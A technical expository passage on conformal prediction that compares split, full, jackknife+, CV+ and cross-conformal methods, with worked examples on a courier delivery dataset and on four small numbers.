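Advice on how to split the data predates this theory. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, report that applied work commonly calibrates on 25% to 33% of the data. They also cite a 2014 study of classifiers by Linusson and colleagues, who recommended 15% to 30%. Linusson and colleagues also recommended at least a few hundred calibration examples unless that leaves too few for training, which doesn't help with a dataset of 100 observations.

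Tassopoulou and colleagues chose their calibration fraction by testing values from 1% to 30% for two brain measures, five kinds of model and target levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, and recording coverage and interval width on held-out subjects. They settled on 20% (414 subjects) because it reached the target coverage without wide intervals. They also found that coverage rose above the target as the calibration fraction increased. This does not follow from the rank argument, since with 414 calibration points and no ties, average coverage can exceed the target by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Chance variation among ten splits of one cohort is a more likely cause.

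These percentages are more consistent than they seem. Das and colleagues' shares leave about 180 of 2,000 points for calibration with kernel regression, 140 of 2,000 with the neural network and 99 of 824 for concrete. At a 90% target, one or two hundred calibration points make the threshold nearly as good as a known one, and further observations help more in training. With 100 observations, it is reasonable to use 19 or 29 for calibration if the model has many weights, and closer to half if it has few.

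### Removing the rounding

A user can avoid the sawtooth and still keep calibration data separate by accepting some randomness. Zeni and colleagues describe "smoothed" conformal predictors, which break ties at random, including the tie of the new score with itself, and so reach coverage of exactly 1−α. With 18 calibration points and a 90% target, the exact position would be 19 × 0.9 = 17.1, so the smoothed method uses the 18th score with probability 0.1 and the 17th otherwise, which gives average coverage of 17.1/19 = 90%. For normal errors, the average threshold drops from 2.13 to 1.75, about what the ordinary method achieves with 19 points. The method adds no assumption about the data, but two analysts with the same deliveries and the same model can report different intervals. It does not help much below the minimum number of calibration points. With eight points, the interval is infinite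 one time in ten.

Interpolation replaces the random choice with a fixed point between neighbouring scores. Zeni and colleagues cite two 2015 works on small calibration sets, one by Johansson and colleagues on interpolating calibration scores and one by Carlsson and colleagues on approximate p-values. In the example, the threshold could lie a tenth of the way from the 17th score to the 18th. The interpolated interval has the same average length as the smoothed version and gives everyone the same answer. Its coverage is at least 17/19, or 89.5%, for any distribution, because the threshold is never below the 17th score. Coverage reaches at least 90% on average under the mild extra assumption that larger errors are always rarer than smaller ones in that part of the tail.

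### Extrapolating beyond the largest score

Neither device produces a useful interval at a level like 99.99% from a thousand calibration points. Pasche and colleagues get one by assuming a shape for the tail of the score distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, shows that the tails of most distributions are close to a generalized Pareto curve beyond a high enough cut-off. This curve has one parameter for scale and one for shape. Their method fits the curve to the calibration scores above a cut-off (the top 5% in their simulations) and uses it to set a threshold beyond the largest observed score.

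The point estimate of the quantile tends to be too low when data are few, so the method adds a safety margin. It estimates the quantile at level 1−α₁, builds a confidence interval for it at level 1−α₂, and uses the upper end as the threshold. If the confidence interval is valid and (1−α₁)(1−α₂) is at least 1−α, the prediction interval has the promised coverage. Setting both α₁ and α₂ to α/2 meets this condition. Coverage now depends on the Pareto approximation and the confidence interval, neither of which is exact in a finite sample, so the method loses the finite-sample guarantee that made the calibration step attractive.

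In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and target levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, the ordinary method mostly gave infinite intervals. The plain extrapolation undercovered with the smaller calibration sets. The most cautious of the three confidence intervals tested, based on the profile likelihood, reached the target in every scenario when the underlying predictions were exact, but undercovered slightly in one scenario with a neural network. It covered more than necessary at the lower target levels. With 1,000 points at the highest level, its computation failed in 85% of runs, though a slightly different cut-off reportedly often fixes this.

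They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare at Bern, calibrating on ten years of daily data and testing on 38. The ordinary method gave infinite intervals at the two highest levels. The extrapolated intervals were finite, and exceedances stayed within the allowed rate for every model they tried. But at 99.99%, only 1.4 exceedances are expected in 38 years, so it is hard to tell from the record whether an interval is correct or somewhat too short or too long. At 99.9%, where both methods work, the extrapolated intervals were not much wider than the ordinary ones, and in some seasons were narrower.

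This helps more with extreme targets than with small samples. A calibration set of 1,000 leaves 50 scores above the cut-off, but a set of 50 would leave only two or three, too few to estimate a shape.

### Borrowing calibration data

The remaining approaches look for calibration information outside the scarce labelled sample, for example in unlabelled cases, which are often easy to obtain. Mazuelas (2025), in *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*, trains a classifier on all the labelled examples and calibrates it on unlabelled ones. Each unlabelled case gets a weight for every possible label, and an optimisation chooses the weights so that a statistical test cannot distinguish the weighted cases from the labelled training examples. The threshold is the usual quantile of the weighted scores. Using the classifier's own predictions as the missing labels would work only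 if the classifier were already very accurate.

The method lets every label go into training, but it then reuses those labels, so the rank argument no longer applies. Mazuelas proves a weaker guarantee for independent draws from one distribution. With high probability, coverage falls short of 1−α by at most a gap that shrinks as both samples grow. The gap also depends on the family of functions used in the test, which must be rich enough to describe the prediction sets but not so rich that it fits noise. On a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a 90% target and 100 to 2,000 calibration images, coverage varied only slightly more than with labelled calibration.

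Synthetic data are another source of calibration cases. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) adds a large pool of cases from a generative model, or real cases from related groups, to a small real calibration set. Its coverage bound requires no similarity between the two, but its prediction sets are more informative than ordinary ones only if the scores of the borrowed cases are distributed much like those of the original calibration set. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines the prediction set from the real data alone with one from the pooled data, and adds a guardrail at a looser level α+ε in case the synthetic data are poor. In its example on protein structures, the target error rate is 5% and the guardrail is 10%. The method suits only users who can accept the looser rate, which is all it guarantees when the borrowed data are poor.

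Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, use synthetic labels from specialised models or general language models to help learn how uncertainty varies from case to case. They correct the bias using cases that have both a trusted and a synthetic label, and set the final threshold using only a separate set of trusted labels. Marginal coverage therefore does not depend on the quality of the synthetic labels, but the minimum of 1/α − 1 trusted calibration points still applies. On eight regression benchmarks, the method produced smaller prediction sets with more even coverage across different kinds of case. In a study of human ratings, labels from a language model brought similar gains, and the size of these gains depended on the labels' quality, number and cost.

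## The case for calibrating on all the data with the test point included

The first conformal method, now called full conformal prediction, uses every observation both to fit the model and to set the threshold. Vovk, Gammerman, Saunders and Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999, a few years before the split method appeared, according to the short history by Angelopoulos and Bates. Full conformal prediction has the same coverage guarantee as the split method.

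The split method calibrates on cases that the model has not trained on. Full conformal prediction instead trains the model on the new case as well, so that it adapts to every case alike. Nobody knows the new case's answer yet, so the method tries every possible answer in turn:

1. Pick a candidate answer y and add the new case, with y as its answer, to the n observations.
2. Fit the model to all n+1 points.
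3. Compute the score of every point with that one model.
4. Keep y if its score is no larger than the old score in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and drop it otherwise.
5. Repeat for every other candidate.

Step 4 uses the split method's rule, with all n observations in place of the m calibration points. The minimum of 1/α − 1 points therefore applies to the whole data set rather than to the calibration set alone.

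### Why the guarantee holds

One of the candidates is the true answer. When the model is trained with that candidate, all n+1 points in its training data are exchangeable observations. We assume the learning algorithm is symmetric, meaning that the fitted model does not depend on the order of the training data. Swapping the new delivery with an old one then leaves the model and the list of scores unchanged, and changes only which score belongs to the new delivery. The new delivery's score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank, so the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1−α.

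Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage depends only on the fit with the true answer. The fits with wrong answers affect the size of the prediction set, and the method needs them only because nobody knows which candidate is true. Lei and colleagues call the procedure "immune to overfitting". The model may well overfit, but it overfits the new case as much as the old ones.

### Four numbers by hand

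Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, with no features, and the target coverage is 80%. The model predicts a new number by averaging its training numbers, as in Royal Holloway's introduction to the subject. Here k = ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the method drops a candidate only if its score is the largest of the five.

| Candidate y | Average of the five | Scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 | Score of y | Result |
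|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0, 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 | 0.0 | keep |
| 6 | 3.6 | 2.6, 1.6, 0.4, 1.4 | 2.4 | keep |
| 7 | 3.8 | 2.8, 1.8, 0.2, 1.2 | 3.2 | drop |

Adding y moves the average to (12 + y)/5. A candidate y above 3 has a score of (4y − 12)/5, and the largest score among the old points is (7 + y)/5, for the number 1. The interval includes y as long as 4y − 12 ≤ 7 + y, or y ≤ 19/3. The data are symmetric around 3, so the lower end is −1/3, and the interval is [−1/3, 19/3].

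With two numbers for training and two for calibration, split conformal prediction would need the third smallest of two scores, which doesn't exist, so its prediction set is the whole line. Using training errors alone gives a short interval. The four old numbers average 3 and their errors are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the threshold is 2 and the interval is [1, 5].

That interval is too short. Suppose the five numbers, including the new one, are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be the new one. If the new number is 6, the other four give the interval [1, 5], which misses it. If it is 1, the others average 4.25 with a largest error of 2.25, and the interval [2, 6.5] misses it. The interval covers the new number in the other three cases, so its coverage is 60%. Full conformal prediction fits all five numbers, and the number 1 has the largest score. The method therefore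 misses only when 1 is the new number, so its coverage is 80%.

The courier firm gains in a similar way. In its least-squares fit with 100 deliveries and 30 features, including the new delivery divides that delivery's error by 1 + h, where h is the term xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x from the variance of new errors, 0.43 on average. Comparing this smaller error with the training-error threshold of 13.8 minutes is equivalent to widening the interval by 43%, from ±13.8 to roughly ±20 minutes. The old errors also change, but very little with this many deliveries. The best split averaged ±22.0 minutes and the even split ±27.1.

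### The split method as a special case

The proof still holds when the model does not change with y. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns a model fixed beforehand is symmetric, because reordering the data does not change its output. With such an algorithm, the five steps reduce to split conformal prediction with the n observations as the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the split method as this special case.

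If the prediction of 3 had been chosen before anyone saw the four numbers, the errors would still be 2, 1, 1 and 2 and the interval would still be [1, 5]. The interval would then have its 80% coverage, which it falls short of when the 3 comes from the numbers.

Vovk (2025), in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, gives a reason not to look beyond full conformal prediction. Take any method that assigns a p-value to each candidate answer, is valid for all exchangeable data and ignores the order of the old observations. We can turn its p-values into scores by giving a higher score to a point that would get a smaller p-value as the new case. Full conformal prediction with these scores gives p-values no larger than the originals, so its prediction sets are no larger either. Methods that are valid only for independent draws might do better, but Vovk proves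 that the gain is limited on average if the data look like independent draws. The theorems are about what some score can achieve, and don't address the difficulty of finding that score or computing its prediction set.

### In-sample calibration

*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from prediction sets to whole forecast distributions, which give a probability for every range of outcomes. In the weakest sense, such a forecast is calibrated if its prediction intervals contain the outcome as often as they should. A forecasting procedure is calibrated in-sample if its forecasts are calibrated for a case drawn at random from its own training data. Any regression that adds its own training errors to its predictions meets this modest requirement, because errors drawn at random from the training errors have, by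 definition, the same distribution as the training errors.

Allen and colleagues add the new case to the training data with each possible answer in turn, and refit the procedure each time to get a forecast for that case. For every value y, they record the lowest and highest probability that any of these forecasts gives to an outcome of at most y, and the two curves form a band. If the data are exchangeable and the procedure is calibrated in-sample on every data set, the band contains a forecast that is calibrated for the new case. That forecast comes from the fit with the true answer, which is among the answers tried. In that fit the new case is a random draw from the n+1 training points, so in-sample calibration applies to it.

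Suppose the data are 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the model is the average. Each refit includes a candidate value for the new number and gives probability 1/5 to each of the five numbers. The probability that the new number is at most 4 is therefore 3/5 if the candidate is above 4 and 4/5 otherwise.

The theorem extends whatever form of calibration the procedure has in-sample to the test point. Regression with training errors gives marginal coverage. Binning, which groups similar cases and forecasts the spread of outcomes in each group, gives a stronger guarantee that among cases given the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. Allen and colleagues prove that only binning procedures have this property. Isotonic distributional regression, which fits distributions that rise with the predictor, has a guarantee between these two in strength, and its in-sample calibration holds even if outcomes do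 not rise with the predictor.

The guarantee does not identify which forecast in the band is calibrated, so it is useful only if the band is thin. In a bin with b old cases the thickness is 1/(b+1), so finer bins give more specific forecasts but thicker bands. The binning and isotonic methods outperformed earlier conformal forecasts on European temperatures and on the length of patients' stays in Swiss intensive care units. But Allen and colleagues formed the bins from a separate part of the data, and they recommend a split for the isotonic method too, to save computing. Their results are therefore better evidence for the benefits of stronger calibration than for the benefits of avoiding a split.

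### The price of refitting

A firm that has 1,000 new parcels a day and tries every whole minute from 1 to 200 needs 200,000 model fits a day, whereas the split method needs one. For some models, one calculation replaces all the refits. In least squares, every prediction, and therefore every error, is a linear function of the candidate value y. The candidate's rank can change only where its absolute error equals that of an old case, which happens at no more than 2n values of y. It is therefore enough to solve 2n linear equations, sort the solutions and check the stretches between them. For the four numbers, the eight solutions are −1/3, 1, 4/3, 2, 4, 14/3, 5 and 19/3, and the smallest and largest are the ends of the interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the same calculation works for ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and for nearest-neighbour and kernel regression.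 A similar method works for the lasso, whose penalty sets many weights to zero, because its predictions are piecewise linear in y.

Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, use such shortcuts for polynomial models that stand in for slow engineering simulations. Each observation requires a simulation run, so they see little use for splitting the data. They also replace the search over candidates with two equations, one for each end of the interval, which they can solve directly when the model includes every polynomial term up to a given degree.

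For other models, the usual approach is to try a grid of candidate answers, but this loses the guarantee. The model trains on the exact answers of the old cases but never on the new case's true answer, which normally falls between two grid points. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by also rounding the old answers to the grid before fitting. A coarse grid then requires few fits but makes the model less accurate.

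Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber (2026), in *Approximating full conformal prediction*, tested how much the lost guarantee matters by simulating 100 observations with 20 to 100 features and a 90% coverage target. They compared the grid, a single gradient step to add the new case, and a reweighting of Bayesian forecasts. All three approximations worked well with few features, but coverage fell far below 90% as the number of features approached 100. A model with that many features fits the rounded answer almost exactly, so the small gap between the rounded and true answers can exceed every error on the old cases.

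Their remedy compares the new case with one old case at a time and applies the same approximation to both. It guarantees only 1−2α coverage and takes n times as much computing, but coverage stayed close to 90% throughout the simulations. On a diabetes data set, a grid calculation taken from earlier research covered 88.8% of cases at a 90% target. The remedy raised this to 90.1% and lengthened the intervals by 2%.

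### Neural networks

Retraining a neural network for every candidate y is impractical. In *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) instead train it once on all the data. They then replace the network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights and calculate how adding the new case would shift them. This makes the errors linear in y, as in ridge regression, so the same crossing-point calculation gives the prediction set. The table shows some of their results at a 90% target, with average coverage in brackets.

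| Data set | Observations | Width, split method | Width, approximate full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 2.55 (89.6%) | 1.59 (87.4%) |
| Boston | 506 | 10.6 (89.6%) | 9.2 (90.6%) |
| Energy | 768 | 1.94 (89.4%) | 1.46 (88.3%) |
| Protein | 45,730 | 13.0 (89.8%) | 10.2 (87.5%) |
| Facebook | 81,311 | 16.4 (90.0%) | 18.4 (90.5%) |

The approximate method gave much shorter intervals on the small data sets, but its coverage fell below the target on two of the three. Tailor and colleagues state that it has no coverage guarantee, and on the protein data the shortfall was too large to attribute to chance. The comparison also somewhat favors the approximate method, because the split method had to set aside half of its training data for calibration, probably more than it needed on the larger sets.

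A variant keeps the guarantee by combining the two approaches. It trains the network on one part of the data, then runs full conformal prediction on the other part with the linear approximation as the model, which it can refit exactly. At the 90% level, its intervals were narrower than those of the plain split method on the yacht data (width 1.99) and the energy data (1.75), but wider on the Boston data (13.1). In a test on locating cat and dog faces in photographs, its regions were 60% smaller than those of the split method, at about the same coverage. The method has to invert a matrix, and the computing time for this grows with the cube of the number of weights, so large networks need further approximations, such as treating only the last layer this way.

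### Algorithms that depend on order

Without symmetry, the proof fails and coverage can fail too. Algorithms that give recent observations more weight, or that process data in order of arrival, can lack this symmetry. An extreme example is an algorithm that ignores the last point in its training set, when the new case always comes last. Every refit on the four numbers then gives an average of 3, and full conformal prediction returns [1, 5], the same invalid interval that training errors gave.

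Shuffling the data at random before each fit solves this, because the theory also covers scores with a random component. It also removes any recency weighting, which the user may have wanted. Other cases need more work. Hatstatt and colleagues found that algorithms that select a few polynomial terms from the data are not symmetric, and had to modify the procedure to keep their intervals valid.

### Models that fit everything

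A model that can fit any n+1 points exactly will also fit the new case exactly, whichever candidate answer is tried. All the scores are then zero, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. This happens with least squares on 100 deliveries when there are more than 100 features, and with the nearest-neighbour method that copies the closest training answer.

With exactly 100 features, the errors at the 101 points have only one degree of freedom. Changing y therefore scales them all by the same factor, and the new case keeps the same rank for practically every y. At a 90% target, the prediction set is the whole line with probability 91/101 and a single point otherwise. Its coverage is 90.1%, as the theory guarantees, but it is useless for prediction.

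When a model fits its training data perfectly, intervals based on training errors have zero width, and those from full conformal prediction are infinite. Only the split method gives a sensible interval, because errors on separate data show how well the model predicts. This is a strong reason for keeping calibration data separate, since large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly.

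Full conformal prediction can avoid this problem by scoring each point with a model fitted to the other n points. Lei and colleagues note that the proof still holds with this score. The new case is scored by a model trained on the old data, and each old case by a model trained on the remaining old cases plus the new one. The errors are no longer zero, and the set is bounded as long as a change in y moves the new case's own error faster than it moves most of the others. For ridge regression, this score needs no extra fits because it equals the ordinary error divided by one minus the point's leverage, which measures how strongly the point's own response affects its fitted value.

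For other models, the leave-one-out score multiplies the number of fits by n+1, on top of the repetition for every candidate. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) gives a formula for large samples that needs less computation. With the leave-one-out score, this formula is the same as the jackknife, an older method that fits one model per old observation and never includes the new case.

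## The case for holding out each observation in turn

The split method trains on none of the cases it scores, while full conformal prediction trains on all of them. An older approach leaves out one observation at a time, fits a model to the rest, and uses that model to score the missing observation. Each observation is scored by a model fitted without it, and each model still uses nearly all the data. Statisticians were already using this idea, called cross-validation, in the 1970s, but only recently found a version with a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

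### The plain jackknife

Let f be the model fitted to all n observations, and f₋ᵢ the model fitted to all of them except observation i. The leave-one-out error of observation i is

Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)|.

For a new case x, the jackknife interval is f(x) plus or minus the k-th smallest of these errors, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before.

In the courier example, the scores come from least-squares models trained on 99 deliveries. Their errors on new deliveries have a variance of 1 + 30/68 ≈ 1.44, compared with 1.43 for the model trained on all 100. The firm therefore gets an interval very close to the ±19.7 minutes it would quote if it knew the right threshold, without setting any deliveries aside.

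There is still a small mismatch, because the model that predicts the new case is trained on n observations, while the models used to compute the leave-one-out errors are each trained on n−1. This rarely matters, but Barber and colleagues show that it can make the jackknife fail completely. Their example again uses the memorising algorithm. After training on 100 points, it predicts 200 for a new case whose true value is 0. Trained on 99, it predicts 198 for the point left out, so every leave-one-out error is 198. The jackknife interval runs from 2 to 398 and never contains the true value. As with training errors, adding a fixed safety margin does not help.

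### What jackknife+ changes

Jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues introduced, uses the same n models and the same errors. The one change is that f₋ᵢ(x), the leave-one-out prediction for the new case, replaces f(x). The interval runs

from the k-th largest of f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest of f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

Replacing every f₋ᵢ(x) with f(x) in the same formula gives the plain jackknife. In the memorising example, all 100 predictions for the new case become 198, so the interval runs from 0 to 396 and includes the true value as an endpoint.

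A small example with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 shows the difference. The model is the average, the target is 80%, and k = 4.

| Left out | Average of the other three | Error R | Average − R | Average + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.67 | −0.33 | 5.00 |

The plain jackknife gives 3 ± 2.67, or [0.33, 5.67]. Jackknife+ takes the smallest number in the fourth column and the largest in the fifth, which gives [−0.33, 6.33], the same interval as full conformal prediction. If the five numbers are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 and each is equally likely to be the new one, the plain jackknife covers the new number in three cases out of five, and jackknife+ covers it in four.

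The interval need not be symmetric around any one prediction, although at the usual levels it always contains the median of the leave-one-out predictions. Two analysts with the same data and the same deterministic algorithm also get the same interval, whereas the split method can give them different intervals because it divides the data at random.

Holding out each observation in turn requires n model fits, plus n predictions for every new case. A firm with 100 recorded deliveries and 1,000 new parcels a day needs 100 fits in total and 100,000 predictions a day, which is far less computation than the 200,000 fits a day that full conformal prediction would take. The leverage formula removes the need to refit for least squares and several smoothing methods, and for a random forest one can ignore the trees that used the held-out observation. For other models, *Accelerating Conformal Prediction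 via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) replaces the n refits with approximations, but needs extra assumptions, such as a bounded density for the answer.

### A tournament between the cases

Barber and colleagues proved that jackknife+ covers the true answer with probability at least 1−2α for any exchangeable data and any symmetric algorithm. At a nominal level of 90%, the guaranteed coverage is therefore 80%.

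For the proof, we compare every pair of the n+1 cases, including the new one with its true answer. For cases i and j, we fit the model to the other n−1 cases and compute the errors at i and j. The case with the larger error wins, and a tie counts as a loss for both. We can't make these comparisons in practice because they require the new case's answer, but the proof only needs them to be well defined.

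Each comparison between the new case and observation i uses the model f₋ᵢ, which was trained on neither. If the true answer lies above the jackknife+ interval, it exceeds f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ for at least (1−α)(n+1) values of i, and for each of these the new case has a larger error than observation i. The same bound holds if the answer lies below the interval. Barber and colleagues call a case "strange" if it has the larger error in at least this many of its n comparisons, so the new case is strange whenever the interval misses.

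Let n = 99 and α = 0.1. Each of the 100 cases is compared with the other 99, and a strange case wins at least 90 of these comparisons and loses at most 9. If s cases are strange, there are s(s−1)/2 comparisons among them, and a strange case loses each one. The strange cases can lose at most 9s comparisons in total, so s(s−1)/2 ≤ 9s, and s is at most 19. In general, s is less than 2α(n+1). Since the cases are exchangeable, the new one is as likely to be strange as any other, so the probability that it is strange is at most 19/100 in this example.

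Full conformal prediction scores every case with one model, so the games would follow a single ranking. Only the top ten cases could then win 90 or more games, and coverage would be 90%. In the tournament each game has its own model, so the results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nineteen cases can form a ring in which each beats the next nine and loses to the nine behind it. If all nineteen also beat the other 81 cases, each wins 90 games.

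Circles cannot occur when the model is the average, because whichever of two numbers is farther from the average of the rest is also farther from the average of all the numbers. This is why jackknife+ and full conformal prediction agreed on the four numbers.

### Cases that reach the bound

The ring can actually occur. Suppose the data are 100 fixed cases in random order, and the algorithm can identify the two missing cases from the 98 it receives. One can rig it to predict the intended loser exactly and the intended winner too low. Jackknife+ then misses whenever the new case is one of the nineteen, so its coverage is exactly 81%. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk with an example of this kind, in which the points are fixed and only their order is random.

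Barber and colleagues also built an example from independent draws. With α = 0.1, slightly fewer than 20% of cases are hard and the rest are easy. The correct answer is 0 for easy cases, which the algorithm predicts perfectly, and a large number, say 1,000, for hard ones. Each hard case carries a random number c between −1 and 1, and the algorithm predicts either 1,000c or −1,000c for it. Each training case has a random sign, and the product of these signs determines which prediction the algorithm makes, so removing a single training case can reverse the predictions for all hard cases at once.

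A new hard case wins against every easy one. Between two hard cases, the one with the lower c wins if the product is positive, and the one with the higher c wins if it is negative. The product depends on which cases are removed, so the new case wins about half of its comparisons with other hard cases, regardless of its c. It therefore wins against the 80% of cases that are easy and about half of the 20% that are hard, which is just enough for the interval to miss it. The intervals miss nearly all hard cases, so coverage is close to 80%.

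The theorem limits coverage in this example to at most 1 − 2α + 6√(log n / n). That limit is 98% for 10,000 observations and 82% for a million, so the theorem proves the point only for very large samples, though Barber and colleagues say a more careful construction would improve the constant 6. The ring shows that the problem can also arise in small samples if the data are exchangeable but not independent.

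### Folds instead of single observations

When fitting n models takes too much computation, one can divide the data into K folds of equal size and leave out one fold at a time. Barber and colleagues call this CV+. It uses the same formula as jackknife+, except that the error for observation i and the matching prediction for the new case both come from the model trained without i's fold. Jackknife+ is the special case K = n.

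For K folds, Barber and colleagues prove coverage of at least

1 − 2α − min{ 2(1−1/K)/(n/K+1), (1−K/n)/(K+1) } ≥ 1 − 2α − √(2/n).

The first term in the braces comes from earlier work by Vovk and colleagues, and the second comes from the tournament argument. The first is small when there are few folds, and the second when there are many. Cases in the same fold share a model and are not compared with each other in the tournament, which allows a few more strange cases. The table applies the bound to the courier firm with 100 deliveries, 30 features and α = 0.1. The third column is for least squares, in standard deviations of the noise.

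| Folds | Deliveries per training set | Standard deviation of new errors | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 1.27 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 90 | 1.23 | 71.8% |
| 20 | 95 | 1.21 | 76.2% |
| 100 | 99 | 1.20 | 80.0% |

With 10,000 observations, the proven coverage for five or ten folds is within a quarter of a percentage point of 80%. Using five or ten folds therefore saves computation with little loss of proven coverage when data are plentiful, and the extra fits of jackknife+ help most when data are scarce.

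Several years before CV+, *Cross-conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proposed a closely related method. The method treats each fold as the calibration set of its own split conformal predictor, trained on the other folds, and pools the ranks. The pooled p-value for a candidate answer y has the same form as in the split method, but it counts over all n observations, comparing each one's score with the score the same model gives y.

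With the absolute error as score, the cross-conformal set always lies inside the CV+ interval. Each observation defines a small interval, f₋ᵢ(x) ± Rᵢ or its fold equivalent. Cross-conformal prediction drops a candidate value y if y lies outside at least (1−α)(n+1) of these intervals, whether above or below. CV+ drops y only if it lies above at least that many or below at least that many. Suppose half the models predict 20 minutes for a parcel and half predict 60, all with errors under 5 minutes. A time of 40 minutes lies outside every small interval, so cross-conformal prediction drops it and returns two separate ranges, while CV+ returns one range that includes it. The tournament proof covers both methods, so the smaller set has the same guarantee.

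In 2012 Vovk had no proof that the method was valid and listed this as an open problem. His evidence was a test of spam prediction on 4,601 emails. In eight random divisions into 3,600 training and 1,001 test emails, the error rate stayed close to α with both five and ten folds. The average confidence of the predictions also varied about half as much between divisions as it did with the split method. An earlier attempt to combine the folds' p-values by Fisher's method gave badly wrong error rates, because that method assumes independence and the p-values, which all concern the same new case, depend heavily on one another.

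### Why coverage is usually near the target

That dependence also explains why the proven and the usual coverage differ. With equal folds, the pooled p-value is nearly the average of the K separate ones. Each separate p-value is valid, meaning that for the true answer it is at most α with probability no more than α, but their average need not be valid. Suppose there are two p-values. When the first is some p below 0.2, the second is 0.2 − p, and otherwise they are equal. Both are uniform between 0 and 1, yet their average is exactly 0.1 with probability 0.2. This is the worst case, since by a general theorem the average of valid p-values is at most α with probability no more than 2α.

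Real folds seldom behave like this, because a case that is hard to predict for one model is usually hard for the others. If all K p-values were identical, their average would be uniform and coverage would be 1−α. If they were independent, the average would concentrate near one half, and the set would almost always contain the true value. *Improving the statistical efficiency of cross-conformal prediction* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2025) cites earlier work that places practice between these two cases, depending on how stable the algorithm is. Barber and colleagues likewise report typical coverage of about 1−α for jackknife+ and at or slightly above 1−α for CV+ and cross-conformal prediction.

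*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem about large samples. Under the model from any one fold, the probability that a fresh case scores below the new case is exactly uniformly distributed. If replacing one training case barely changes the scores, these probabilities are nearly equal across folds, so their average is nearly uniform and coverage tends to 1−α. The theorem requires that the scores have a bounded density and that the change per replaced case shrink somewhat faster than 1/√n. Lei considers this rate plausible, since the change is often of order 1/n. The hard cases in the construction above violate this condition, because removing one observation can reverse their predictions at any sample size. The theorem also gives no figure for a firm with 100 deliveries. The bounds for stable algorithms by Barber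 and colleagues are more useful there.

Too much randomness in the procedure can also spoil the usual behaviour. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions*, extend the method to forecasts of whole distributions and describe it as valid only empirically and "in the absence of excessive randomization". All these figures are averages over training sets. According to *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, negative results about jackknife+'s coverage for a single fitted predictor also apply to cross-conformal prediction.

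### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Gasparin and Ramdas start from a version of cross-conformal prediction that averages the K p-values exactly and has a proven coverage of 1−2α for any K. They shrink its prediction sets while keeping that guarantee. One variant draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and keeps y only if the average p-value exceeds α(2−U), which lies between 0.1 and 0.2 when α = 0.1. In the example of the two reflected p-values, the higher threshold changes nothing, because the average never falls between 0.1 and 0.2. A second variant keeps y only if every running average of the p-values (the first alone, the first two, the first three and so on) exceeds α. It relies on folds of equal size being exchangeable. A third variant combines the two.

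When the folds nearly agree, the random threshold lowers coverage. The average p-value is then close to uniform and the threshold averages 0.15, so the prediction sets should miss 15% of answers. On a data set of news articles, coverage with this variant was about 85% for all three learning algorithms tested, compared with 90% for ordinary cross-conformal prediction. The second variant, which has no random threshold, kept coverage close to 90% and shrank the sets only a little.

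A firm could also reach 85% by running the ordinary method at α = 0.15, but its proven coverage would then drop to about 70%, whereas the new variants keep it at 80%. The variants suit someone who cares about the proven level and sees any extra coverage as waste. Someone who chose cross-conformal prediction because it usually covers 90% would be better off without them. Randomisation also lets a user redraw U until the interval looks good, which Gasparin and Ramdas call "interval-hacking".

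### Getting a proven 90%

The simplest way to guarantee 90% coverage is to run jackknife+ at α = 0.05, because its guarantee is 1 − 2α. This raises the minimum number of observations from 9 to 19. Coverage will usually be about 95%, and with normal errors the interval is 19% wider than at α = 0.1, or about ±23.5 minutes for the courier firm. The exact-average version of cross-conformal prediction, which uses folds, has the same guarantee, but α(m+1) must be above 1, where m is the fold size. Otherwise the prediction set contains every possible answer. At α = 0.05, each fold therefore needs at least 20 deliveries.

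Barber and colleagues offer another route, the jackknife-minmax interval, which runs

from the smallest f₋ᵢ(x) minus the k-th smallest Rᵢ to the largest f₋ᵢ(x) plus the k-th smallest Rᵢ.

The jackknife-minmax interval always contains the jackknife+ interval and covers with probability at least 1−α. Its proof changes the tournament so that a case wins a game only if its smallest error under any of its models exceeds the opponent's error in that game. The strange case with the lowest smallest error then cannot beat any other strange case. Its (1−α)(n+1) wins must all be against ordinary cases, so at most α(n+1) cases can be strange. In the courier example, the most extreme of the 100 leave-one-out predictions typically lies two or three minutes from the middle one, so the interval is about ±22 minutes.

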